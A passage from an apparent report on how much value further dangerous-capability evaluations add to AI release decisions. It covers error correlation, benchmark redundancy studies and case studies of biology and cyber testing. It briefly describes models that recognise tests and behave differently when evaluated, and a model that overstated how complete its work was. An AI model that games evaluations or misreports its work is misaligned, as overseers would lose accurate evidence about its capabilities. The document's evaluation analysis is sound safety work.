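The check alone doesn't change the probability of danger, which is 10% whether elicitation worked or failed. At a loss ratio of 49, the evaluation alone has no value, because a clean result leaves a 2.4% probability of danger, which is too high to release the model. With both, the developer can release the 630 safe models that passed a working evaluation and no dangerous ones. The check therefore adds 0.63, compared with 0.533 for an independent second evaluation.

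Shah and colleagues' formula would put the check's interaction at zero. Judged by its stand-alone error rates, the check provides no evidence about danger at any prior, so the formula assigns it no value after the first evaluation either. The formula overstated the interaction for an exact copy by 0.533, and here it understates the interaction by 0.63.

At a loss ratio of 300, the check still adds 0.63, while an independent second evaluation adds nothing. At a loss ratio of 19, the second evaluation adds slightly more than the check, 0.22 against 0.20. The check adds nothing at loss ratios below 9, because a developer willing to release a model with a 10% probability of danger will release after any clean result, whether or not elicitation worked.

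These figures depend heavily on the assumption that failed elicitation explains every miss. If it explained only half of them, and the overall error rates stayed the same, the check would add 0.23 at a loss ratio of 49. At that ratio, the check would add more than an independent second evaluation only if failed elicitation explained at least 88% of misses. The check could also make mistakes. If it overlooked one failed elicitation in ten, it would still add 0.55 at a loss ratio of 49, but at a loss ratio of 300 its value would drop from 0.63 to 0.05.

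However, a developer that discovers failed elicitation can fix the problem and rerun the evaluation. If the rerun always worked, it would clear another 157.5 safe models per 1,000 on average. The check and the rerun together would then add 0.79 at a loss ratio of 49, before subtracting the cost of running them.

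## Estimating how far two evaluations share their errors

A second evaluation can lose all its value if it shares enough errors with the first, so a developer needs to estimate the correlation between their errors. Running both evaluations on many past models gives only the raw correlation between their results, which can be high even when the evaluations share no errors.

### Why agreement is the wrong number

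Two good evaluations tend to agree because both are usually right. In the running example, two evaluations with independent errors both raise an alarm on 73 of every 1,000 models. If the alarms themselves were independent, the figure would be about 29. It is higher because dangerous models tend to set off both evaluations. The raw correlation between the alarms is therefore 0.31, although the error correlation is zero. If half of all models were dangerous, the raw correlation would be 0.49, with no change to either evaluation.

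When the two evaluations have the same error rates and an error correlation of r, the relationship is:

raw correlation = d + (1 − d)r

Here d is the raw correlation the two evaluations would have if they shared no errors. It depends on their accuracy and on the mix of models.

| Models in the sample | Dangerous models caught | False alarm rate | Raw correlation, r = 0 | Raw correlation, r = 0.5 |
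|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% dangerous | 80% | 10% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 50% dangerous | 80% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 10% dangerous | 95% | 1% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| All safe | 80% | 10% | 0 | 0.50 |

A raw correlation of 0.66 means an error correlation of 0.5 if 10% of the models are dangerous, but only 0.32 if half are.

The third row shows why a high raw correlation does not make a test redundant. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) describes two pairs of robotics-related benchmarks as substitutes because their rank correlations across about 50 models exceed 0.8. Two excellent evaluations with independent errors would also correlate above 0.8. At a loss ratio of 19, adding the second would still remove 78% of the loss that the first leaves, while adding a copy of the first would remove none.

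In the last row, where every model is equally dangerous, the raw correlation equals the error correlation. A developer can therefore measure shared false alarms directly by testing old or weak models it knows are safe. It needs models it knows are dangerous to measure shared misses, but it will have few of those.

Low raw correlations can also mislead. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares how often 32 language models refused risky biology requests with a separate measure of how risky their outputs were. The correlation across all the models was −0.05. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests all scored very low on risk, but among the other 27, models that refused more scored higher on risk, with a correlation of 0.47. The paper attributes this positive correlation to capability, since the models that refused some requests were also better at biology than those that refused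 few.

### What the redundancy studies measured

Several 2026 studies examine how many commonly used benchmarks are redundant. They all use scores across models, so they measure raw agreement.

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analyzed the scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. They calculated an effective number of dimensions by finding the independent directions along which scores vary, squaring each direction's share of the variance, and taking the inverse of the sum. This number would be 6 if six directions explained equal shares of the variance and 1 if a single direction explained all of it. For the leaderboard, it was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

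A low effective dimension is good evidence that a composite score counts some abilities twice, but weak evidence about shared errors, because accurate tests of the same thing also produce one. The two excellent evaluations in the table have independent errors, yet the same formula would give them an effective dimension of only 1.16.

Sha and Zhao stress that their results depend on the models in the sample. The effective dimension ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subgroups. When they sorted models by overall score, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. One pair of benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.5 across all the models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Dangerous-capability evaluations matter most for the strongest models, so a figure from a broad leaderboard may overstate how redundant those evaluations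 are.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, studied more recent models, collecting public scores for 84 of them on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, but two underlying factors were enough to predict most of the missing ones. Using five well-chosen benchmarks, they predicted the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

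Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median partly because a few large misses would dominate an average, and it suits their purpose of judging roughly where a model stands. For a release decision, however, those large misses may be the errors that matter. A developer most needs to catch a model that does far better on one dangerous task than its other scores predict. They also caution that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary, since running it can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data before.

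Their data also contain little evidence about any one pair of benchmarks. Often only 5 to 12 models had scores on both, and the largest complete table covering 13 benchmarks contained six models. With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) calls a version of this dataset "estimation-limited" for this reason.

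Smola's method selects the benchmarks that best predict all the others. It can leave out a benchmark that is unlike the others, because its scores don't help predict theirs. This makes sense for summarizing a model's abilities, but a developer worried about one unusual danger might need the test it omits.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided missing scores by running every test themselves. They tested eight models, each with two sets of supporting software, on 54 benchmarks for AI agents. They then picked benchmarks one at a time to cover as many distinct rankings of these 16 configurations as possible. After 12 picks, each of the other 42 benchmarks had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one already chosen. The shortlist is useful for ranking agents, but the 16 configurations come from only eight models, and two tests with a correlation of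 0.7 can easily disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Studies of biology and cyber tests

Shi and colleagues included a few benchmarks related to the dangers that developers worry about. LAB-Bench, a biology research test, was among those that the other benchmarks predicted poorly. The tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, were unusually varied. Three tasks typically reproduced a benchmark's ranking of the systems with a correlation of about 0.92, but for CyberGym the correlation was 0.75. Both results suggest that general benchmarks cannot replace these tests, though a test may also be hard to predict because it is noisy.

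*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of cyber tests alone. The researchers ran ten models on eight benchmarks containing 23 tasks, and a single factor explained 95.25% of the variance in scores. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.4, and a spread of ability that wide would make almost any set of competent tests agree. The tasks mostly cover knowledge and analysis, such as rating the severity of a vulnerability or identifying who was behind an attack, so the result may not carry over to tests of breaking into a network.

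Despite that single factor, tasks on the same subject could rank the models differently. Two benchmarks' rankings of the ten models correlated at only 0.29 on severity ratings and 0.24 on attribution. Berriche and colleagues trace this largely to different scoring rules, such as whether a partly correct answer earned credit. A low correlation between two tests may therefore reflect how they assign points rather than new information about the model.

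*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds three underlying abilities across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. But these benchmarks mostly measure behavior, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or repeats common falsehoods. A model can refuse reliably and still have a dangerous capability that someone could draw out.

None of these studies compares evaluations on models whose true level of danger is known, so none measures how strongly the evaluations' errors are correlated. A developer has to estimate this instead by asking what would cause two evaluations to be wrong together.

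### Where shared errors come from

The table lists six causes of shared error and shows whether changing the evaluator, the method or the threat model would remove each one. A threat model is an account of who might cause harm with the AI and how.

| Cause | New evaluator | New method | New threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Often, with its own setup and enough time | Only if elicitation improves too | No |
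| Same model version or access limits | Only with better access | Rarely | No |
| Overlapping questions | Only if it writes new ones | Usually | Usually |
| Shared graders | Only if it brings its own | Yes, if it scores differently | No |
| Same gap between test and threat | No | Yes, if it is closer to the real task | Only if the scenario was wrong |
| Models that recognize tests | No | Sometimes | No |

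Berriche and colleagues found an extreme example of failed elicitation. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a benchmark that limited answers to five tokens (word fragments). The service running the model required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. An outside team could have avoided this error by writing its own code. Using a different method doesn't guarantee better elicitation, since participants in an uplift trial may be worse than the developer's staff at getting help from a model.

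If every team tests the same early version of a model, they will all miss abilities that it gains later in training. Outside evaluators may also have to test a model with safeguards that hide what it can do. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them versions without those safeguards, and access to the model's written reasoning, which helps distinguish a refusal from an inability. Only the developer can grant this access, so hiring another evaluator on the same terms doesn't fix the problem.

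Two evaluations may share questions, because developers and evaluators draw on a small pool of biology tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) both use SecureBio's virology test, and Meta's report also uses LAB-Bench. An outside team that chose the same test would add little to what the developer already had. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that scores can be too high if a model saw similar questions in training. Two evaluations that use the same questions would then share false alarms as well as misses.

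Writing new questions removes only some of the errors that two evaluations share. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, for which OpenAI had scientists write up 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online. That prevents overlap with the training data and with other tests. But according to *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), at least two other biology benchmarks have the same basic design, in which the model must find a mistake planted in a procedure. If finding planted mistakes is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, all three benchmarks will mislead in the same way.

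Many evaluations use a language model to mark answers. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the best language-model judge caught only 17.5% of the outputs that a separate functional analysis had flagged as risky. Two evaluations that relied on this judge would miss most of the same problems, however different their questions were. Berriche and colleagues used one fixed judge to make scores from different benchmarks comparable. This is sensible for ranking models, but every benchmark's scores then include that judge's mistakes. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends checking an AI agent's work with an algorithm wherever possible.

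*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that written tests may not predict whether a model could help someone succeed in a laboratory. Adding more written tests would not remove this weakness, even if different organizations ran them. *BioTIER* (2026) points to uplift studies as a more direct test. But a different method won't help if both evaluations assume the wrong scenario. A developer that considers only novices working alone could run both a written test and a laboratory trial and still miss the danger from a trained team.

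A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could produce clean results for every evaluator. Changing the method helps only if the new evaluation looks more like ordinary use. Evaluators with access to the model's reasoning may also be able to tell whether a poor result reflects the model's real limits.

Most of these causes lead both evaluations to miss the same capabilities, and a new evaluator reliably removes few of the causes unless the setup, the questions or the access also changes.

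### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers have faced a similar problem with software for nuclear plants and other critical systems. They sometimes support a safety claim with two "legs," each with its own evidence and assumptions. One leg might be a long series of tests without a failure, and the other a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated how much the second leg helps. In their example, each leg gives 90% confidence in the claim if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. They cautiously treat the claim as false if no leg has true assumptions, so one leg alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence. With two legs, confidence depends on the chance that both sets of assumptions are false:

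| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81% |

In the last row, the assumptions always fail together, so the second leg adds no confidence. The calculation also assumes that two sound legs are no better than one. The gain can be larger when the legs use different kinds of evidence. If the second leg is a proof that makes the claim certain when its assumptions are true, and the two legs' assumptions are independent, confidence rises to 98.1%.

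Bloomfield and Littlewood note that some legs differ only in the people who analyze the evidence. They are wary of relying on a variety of experts and cite research showing that physicists around the world were overconfident in their measurements of physical constants for more than a century.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model in which two "legs," testing and proof, support the claim that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The testing leg depends on an "oracle," which decides whether the system responded correctly in each test. The proof leg depends on the specification. Either the oracle or the specification could be wrong, and someone who misunderstood what the system should do might get both wrong. They measured the remaining doubt as the probability that the claim is false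 even though the system passed.

In their most favorable example, each leg alone leaves about 12% doubt, and both legs together leave 4.5%. They describe the two assumptions as positively related, but the probabilities they use make an incorrect oracle *less* likely when the specification is incorrect. The table below applies their formula to other cases, keeping the overall chance of each mistake the same.

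| Relationship between the two mistakes | Testing alone | Proof alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, as in their example | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Independent | 13% | 12% | 6.9% |
| Positive, equally strong | 13% | 12% | 9.1% |

In the last row, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. The large improvement in the original example required legs whose weaknesses offset each other.

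Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful result from a second leg can reduce confidence. In one case, confidence was 80% before any evidence, 96.6% after a successful proof alone and 99.96% after successful tests alone, but only 96.7% after both. Their model assumes that any system will pass a check against an incorrect specification, so a pass is partly evidence that the specification is wrong. In this case, adding the proof to the tests raised the chance of an incorrect specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, which undermines the tests. They acknowledge that some of the numbers behind this case look unrealistic, and they could not find a case where successful tests lowered confidence after a proof had raised it.

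A second clean result can also raise the probability of danger in the running example. If the evaluations share all their misses but have independent false alarms, the probability is 2.4% after one clean result and 2.7% after two. It rises because the second evaluation passes every dangerous model that the first missed but flags some of the safe models that the first passed.

AI safety arguments have made little use of these calculations. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a small fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They treated the fragment's seven components as independent and all necessary, so 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They expected high confidence in the whole argument to be even harder to reach. They suggested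 that several different arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach, but left the idea for later work.

### Bounding the error correlation

Littlewood and Wright recommend "what if" calculations to see how dependence affects confidence before anyone pays for the evidence. A developer can do the same for a second evaluation, without knowing which past models were dangerous:

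1. Calculate what the second evaluation adds at different error correlations.
2. Find the correlation at which it stops being worth running.
3. Ask whether the true correlation could plausibly be that high.

This is easier than estimating the correlation itself, and it requires few judgments when there are only two evaluations with two possible results each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links each part of its risk model to a single benchmark, because the number of judgments experts must make grows geometrically if they consider every combination of scores. Here, experts need to consider only two correlations, m among dangerous models and f among safe models.

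Setting f to zero is the cautious choice in the running example, because shared false alarms would make the second evaluation more valuable. That leaves m, which few people can judge directly. It helps to turn it into a share of misses. Suppose some problem causes both evaluations to miss a fraction s of all dangerous models, and that their other misses are independent. Since each evaluation misses 20% of dangerous models in total:

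m = 4s / (1 − s)

If half of each evaluation's misses have a common cause, s is 0.1 and m is 0.44. The table shows where the second evaluation's value first falls to zero, ignoring its cost.

| Loss ratio | Second adds with no shared errors | Value of m at which it adds nothing | Share of misses with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 77% |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 86% |
| 49 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 73% |
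| 100 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 24% |

The developer can now ask its experts a more natural question: if the first evaluation missed a dangerous model, how likely is it that the second would miss it for the same reason? At a loss ratio of 49, the second evaluation is useful unless the answer is above 73%. At a loss ratio of 100, it is useless even if the answer is only 25%.

Including the cost of the second evaluation makes the test stricter. If that cost is 0.1 units per model, the limit falls from 77% to 46% at a loss ratio of 19, and from 73% to 61% at a loss ratio of 49.

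Knowing the causes of shared error helps with the last step. As an invented example, suppose experts attribute 40% of the first evaluation's misses to weak elicitation, 30% to the gap between written tests and laboratory work, 10% to its graders and 20% to the model recognizing that it is being tested. An outside team plans to use the same questions and graders but do its own elicitation. Another team plans a laboratory study with better elicitation and different scoring. Both new evaluations have the same error rates as the first.

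If the outside team's questions also make it easier for the model to recognize the test as one it has seen before, the team's evaluation could share up to 60% of the misses. The laboratory study might share only the 20% caused by test recognition.

| Second evaluation | Share of misses in common | m | Adds at loss ratio 19 | Adds at 49 | Adds at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside team, same questions and graders | 60% | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0 |
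| Laboratory study, different scoring | 20% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The experts' shares could be quite wrong without changing the ranking of these two options. It is less certain whether the outside team's work is worth its cost. If a plausible range for m includes the break-even point, the developer can try to remove a shared cause of error before paying for the evaluation. Giving the outside team new questions and graders might increase the evaluation's value more than giving it more time.

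Past results will rarely narrow the range much. In the running example, the two evaluations disagree on 19.4% of models if they share no errors, and on 16.2% if they share every miss but no false alarms. Across 16 models, that is about 3.1 disagreements versus 2.6. Most disagreements involve safe models, so even a long record of them is weak evidence of whether the evaluations would miss the same dangerous one.

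A developer can learn much more from a few informative cases. Suppose later work shows that the first evaluation missed a dangerous capability in five past models, and the developer then runs the second evaluation on those models. If m were 0.68, the second evaluation would have only about a 26% chance of catching each one, and less than a 2% chance of catching four or more. If it did catch four, a developer with a loss ratio of 49 could be fairly confident that m was below the break-even point. The past models have to be similar enough to the new one for the evaluations' errors on them to be a guide, and the developer must run the second evaluation as it would have before learning what the first had missed.

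## Applying the test to published release decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card with each major release, and outside evaluators sometimes publish their own reports. Readers can use these documents to judge whether any plausible result from each later evaluation would have changed the developer's release decision or its choice of safeguards. Developers rarely publish the order in which they ran their tests, so "later" here means that the developer already had other evidence about the same danger, often from an earlier model.

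| Model and danger | Later evaluation | What the developer did | Could a result have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, known biological weapons | Automated virology tests | Kept existing safeguards | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | Outside tests of knowledge | Kept treating the models as High | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, AI research | Outside test by METR | Released the model | Probably not |
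| Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, new biological weapons | Expert red teaming and team exercises | Released the models with strong biology safeguards | Cannot tell |
| Claude Opus 5, biology | Human trials, in place of a comparison with a stronger model | Used lighter safeguards than for Mythos 5 | Cannot tell |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, biology | Outside test of refusals | Began with a limited release | Cannot tell |
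| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks | Further tests after OpenAI had tightened its controls | Restricted the most advanced uses | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | Outside test of refusals | Strengthened refusals before release | Yes, and one did |

### When the safeguards are already in place

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and relaxes some of those blocks.

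Anthropic ran three kinds of automated tests for its lower biology threshold, which concerns help with known weapons. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On SecureBio's virology test it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. The third test measures whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past synthesis companies' screening. The model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, which is below even Anthropic's "low concern" level.

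Two of the three kinds of tests gave alarms and one gave a clean result. Anthropic would have taken the same action after three alarms, and almost certainly after three clean results, because it had already treated earlier models as over this threshold without being sure that they were, and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than those models. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place.

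A virology score would have to fall a long way before it mattered to a release decision. Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI score roughly 0.54 to 0.61, more than twice the expert average. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. The differences between models are now about as small as the effect of changing the test's settings, and no plausible result would put a new model as low as the expert average.

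OpenAI is in the same position. It rated GPT-5.6 High in biology, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. It scored 68% on the test of facts that only a handful of specialists know, about nine points above its predecessor. But OpenAI's earlier models had also beaten every expert, so these scores could not have lowered GPT-5.6's rating below High. They also could not have raised it to Critical, which requires much more than answering difficult questions.

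GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and scored much like the model before it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a gain of about three points on the virology test and lower scores on two others. A reader who knew only that OpenAI would rate the model at least High could have predicted that these tests would not affect the release.

OpenAI partly separates the tests that inform its ratings from those that do not. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biology evaluations for the High threshold, evaluations for the Critical threshold and "additional informational assessments" under separate headings. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished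 results for this test from seven academics. Exploratory tests probably add nothing to the current decision, but they can help with later ones, because a score on a new test is hard to interpret until several models have taken it.

Developers can also adjust the strength of safeguards they have already adopted. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them stopped harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Another test of the model's knowledge could hardly have informed this change, which depended on how often the filters stopped harmless requests.

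### When people have the deciding vote

Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns new weapons, and its automated tests did not settle whether Mythos 5.1 meets it. Anthropic ran two of these tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In the first, a model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences without being told what they measure, then predicts the values of other sequences and designs better ones. Dyno has given this task to 57 people since 2018. Mythos 5.1 did better than three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. In the second test, a model predicts which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 beat a specialized protein model at this using reasoning alone.

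Both results passed Anthropic's benchmarks for notable capability, so they were alarms as this report uses the term. Anthropic describes each test as a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the skill it measures. If that is right, a model that failed would probably be below the threshold, and further testing would add little. Because Mythos 5.1 passed, the decision depended on the evaluations with people.

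Those evaluations gave mixed results. In red teaming, biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saved experts meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights that only a few people in the world could provide.

The results of a team exercise were more worrying. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the three generalist teams. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of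 expertise.

Anthropic nevertheless judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. It cited a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist. However, most participants in these exercises used an earlier version without refusal training, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. The exercises are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that Mythos 5.1 itself is below the threshold.

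It is unclear whether worse findings would have changed the safeguards. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than its weaker models, although it judged both to be below the threshold, so it had fewer left to add. Better findings might not have changed the safeguards either. The biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, and Anthropic still kept the stronger safeguards. Anthropic has not published the ratings that would lead it to add or remove safeguards.

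The same problem arose with Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic ran another exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write research plans, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have treated 30 days as crossing the threshold or discounted that estimate because the plans scored low on feasibility.

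Google uses an intermediate level that could help with this. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's document, notes that the model reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level above it. An alert shows when a closer evaluation is due. Outsiders would also need to know which findings would count as reaching the critical level to judge whether that evaluation could change the release decision.

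### An outside test built on inside data

For AI research, Anthropic relied even less on formal tests. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or if AI has dramatically sped up the company's progress. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of the automated research tasks, so Anthropic did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence was that its staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior staff.

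Months of ordinary work can expose faults that a short task would miss. Staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was. Anthropic also built a harder test from real problems that its engineers had solved, and it expects that a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85%. Outsiders can treat a lower score as evidence that a model has not crossed the threshold, but a higher score would not be enough to show that it has.

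Still, staff impressions can be wrong. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, they reported on average that it made them about four times as productive. But Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their own gains.

METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. But METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. If those scores were misleading, both assessments would be wrong. METR also ran three tests of its own over ten business days. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where it could measure its progress continuously. It was below expert level on the two that required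 more judgment, open-ended research and evaluating arguments.

Most of the new information came from these three tests, since Anthropic had already seen its own data. METR's analysis of that data could still have exposed a mistake. METR also cautioned that it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Events in November suggest that a different result from one outside test of Mythos 5.1 probably would not have stopped its release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 and judged that it was below the AI research threshold. Mowshowitz objected, citing a recent METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but Fable 5.2 stayed on the market despite the changed determination. A different result for Mythos 5.1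 might have led to closer monitoring inside the company or a different argument in the next Risk Report, and METR's work could be worthwhile for those decisions.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's borderline risk judgments as ultimately "a function of vibes," though he thinks most of them turn out well. If he is right, outsiders cannot work out in advance which evidence would change Anthropic's mind, even if its judgment is good.

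### When a comparison replaces a trial

Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials and other demanding work for some models that do not advance the frontier, because that work is unlikely to change its risk assessment. This reasoning is close to the adds-nothing test, but "unlikely to" is weaker than the test's "could not."

In the three-action example, a developer that puts the probability of danger at 1% should release its model without safeguards. A perfectly accurate trial would leave that choice unchanged 99 times in 100. It would still be worth 0.19 times the cost of holding back a safe model, or $19 million if that cost is $100 million, because releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do so much harm. Real trials are less accurate and may cost too much, but a developer can't reject one just because it expects the trial to find no danger.

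Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes the model as close to Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker in biology and offensive hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided training it in those areas. Anthropic gave Opus 5 lighter biology safeguards than it gave Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 was below the threshold for new weapons and Opus 5 was weaker, a separate trial was unlikely to find that Opus 5 had crossed it.

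But that argument does not settle which safeguards Opus 5 needed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were nearly level on some of Anthropic's later tests. Opus 5 scored slightly higher on an index that combines many benchmarks and set the earlier record on one part of the RNA test. A human trial might have found Opus 5 as helpful as Mythos 5 for dangerous biology, and the same caution would then have meant using the same safeguards for both. Anthropic chose the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and no published threshold required them, so it is impossible to say how similar the models would have had to be for Opus 5 to need them too.

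The comparison also carries over any mistake in the evaluation of the stronger model. If Mythos 5 had looked safe only because experts failed to draw out what it could do, judging Opus 5 to be weaker would have made Opus 5 look safe because of the same mistake.

### Results that did change something

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra contains the clearest example of a later evaluation that changed a release. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters, called classifiers, that block requests and answers. SecureBio received access on October 26, three weeks before the release, and tested several versions, including one with the biology classifiers turned off.

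One of SecureBio's tests asks a model for help in getting dangerous DNA past screening systems. Earlier OpenAI models refused every such request, even without classifiers, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help, but a user might have been able to apply the same advice to the original. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version of the model that refused every request.

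With all its safeguards on, the model had refused every request even before the fix. The fix therefore matters when someone has found a way around the classifiers or OpenAI has turned them off for a trusted user. This makes it less valuable than it first appears, but it took little work and was ready in time.

SecureBio had earlier run the same test on GPT-6 Astra, which refused every request, so the result changed nothing. That test seems redundant only in hindsight, because SecureBio could not have known beforehand which model would fail. A developer that had dropped the test after a run of perfect scores would have missed the failure in GPT-6.2.

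Agreement is also the normal outcome of an evaluation that is worth running. In the running example, with a loss ratio of 19 and independent errors, a second evaluation agrees with a clean first result 88% of the time, and all its value comes from the other 12%. Across all models, it changes the decision about one time in ten. So even if every evaluation had been worth running, we would expect only about one or two later evaluations to have had a visible effect in a short list of releases. Evaluations are marked "No" in the table because no plausible result could have affected the decision, not because they agreed with earlier evidence.

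OpenAI's own tests led to another late change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that it adjusted what both models would refuse after finding that they had become easier to trick into giving dangerous help. In both these cases, the result that mattered came from testing the safeguards. A developer that has decided to release a model with safeguards still has to find out whether they work, and new results can easily change how it builds them.

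SecureBio also tested refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had released it to a limited group. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of harmless requests. A result like this could have justified stronger safeguards before the model reached more people. But OpenAI's framework sets no minimum refusal rate for safeguards, so it is unclear whether 66%, or even 40%, would have led to a change.

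### Tests that could have lifted restrictions

OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra before it finished testing whether the model was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It encrypted copies of the model and monitored all work in which the model used tools. In its post on preparing for Astra, OpenAI recalled that it had also strengthened its biology safeguards early, in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

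If the later tests had raised an alarm, they would have supported keeping OpenAI's existing internal controls. A clean result could have let OpenAI drop some of these costly controls. The results also affected what the public would get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the Critical rating, meaning the model can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI extended its monitoring to outside users, which took significant computing power. At first, only a group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, as OpenAI had announced before the launch.

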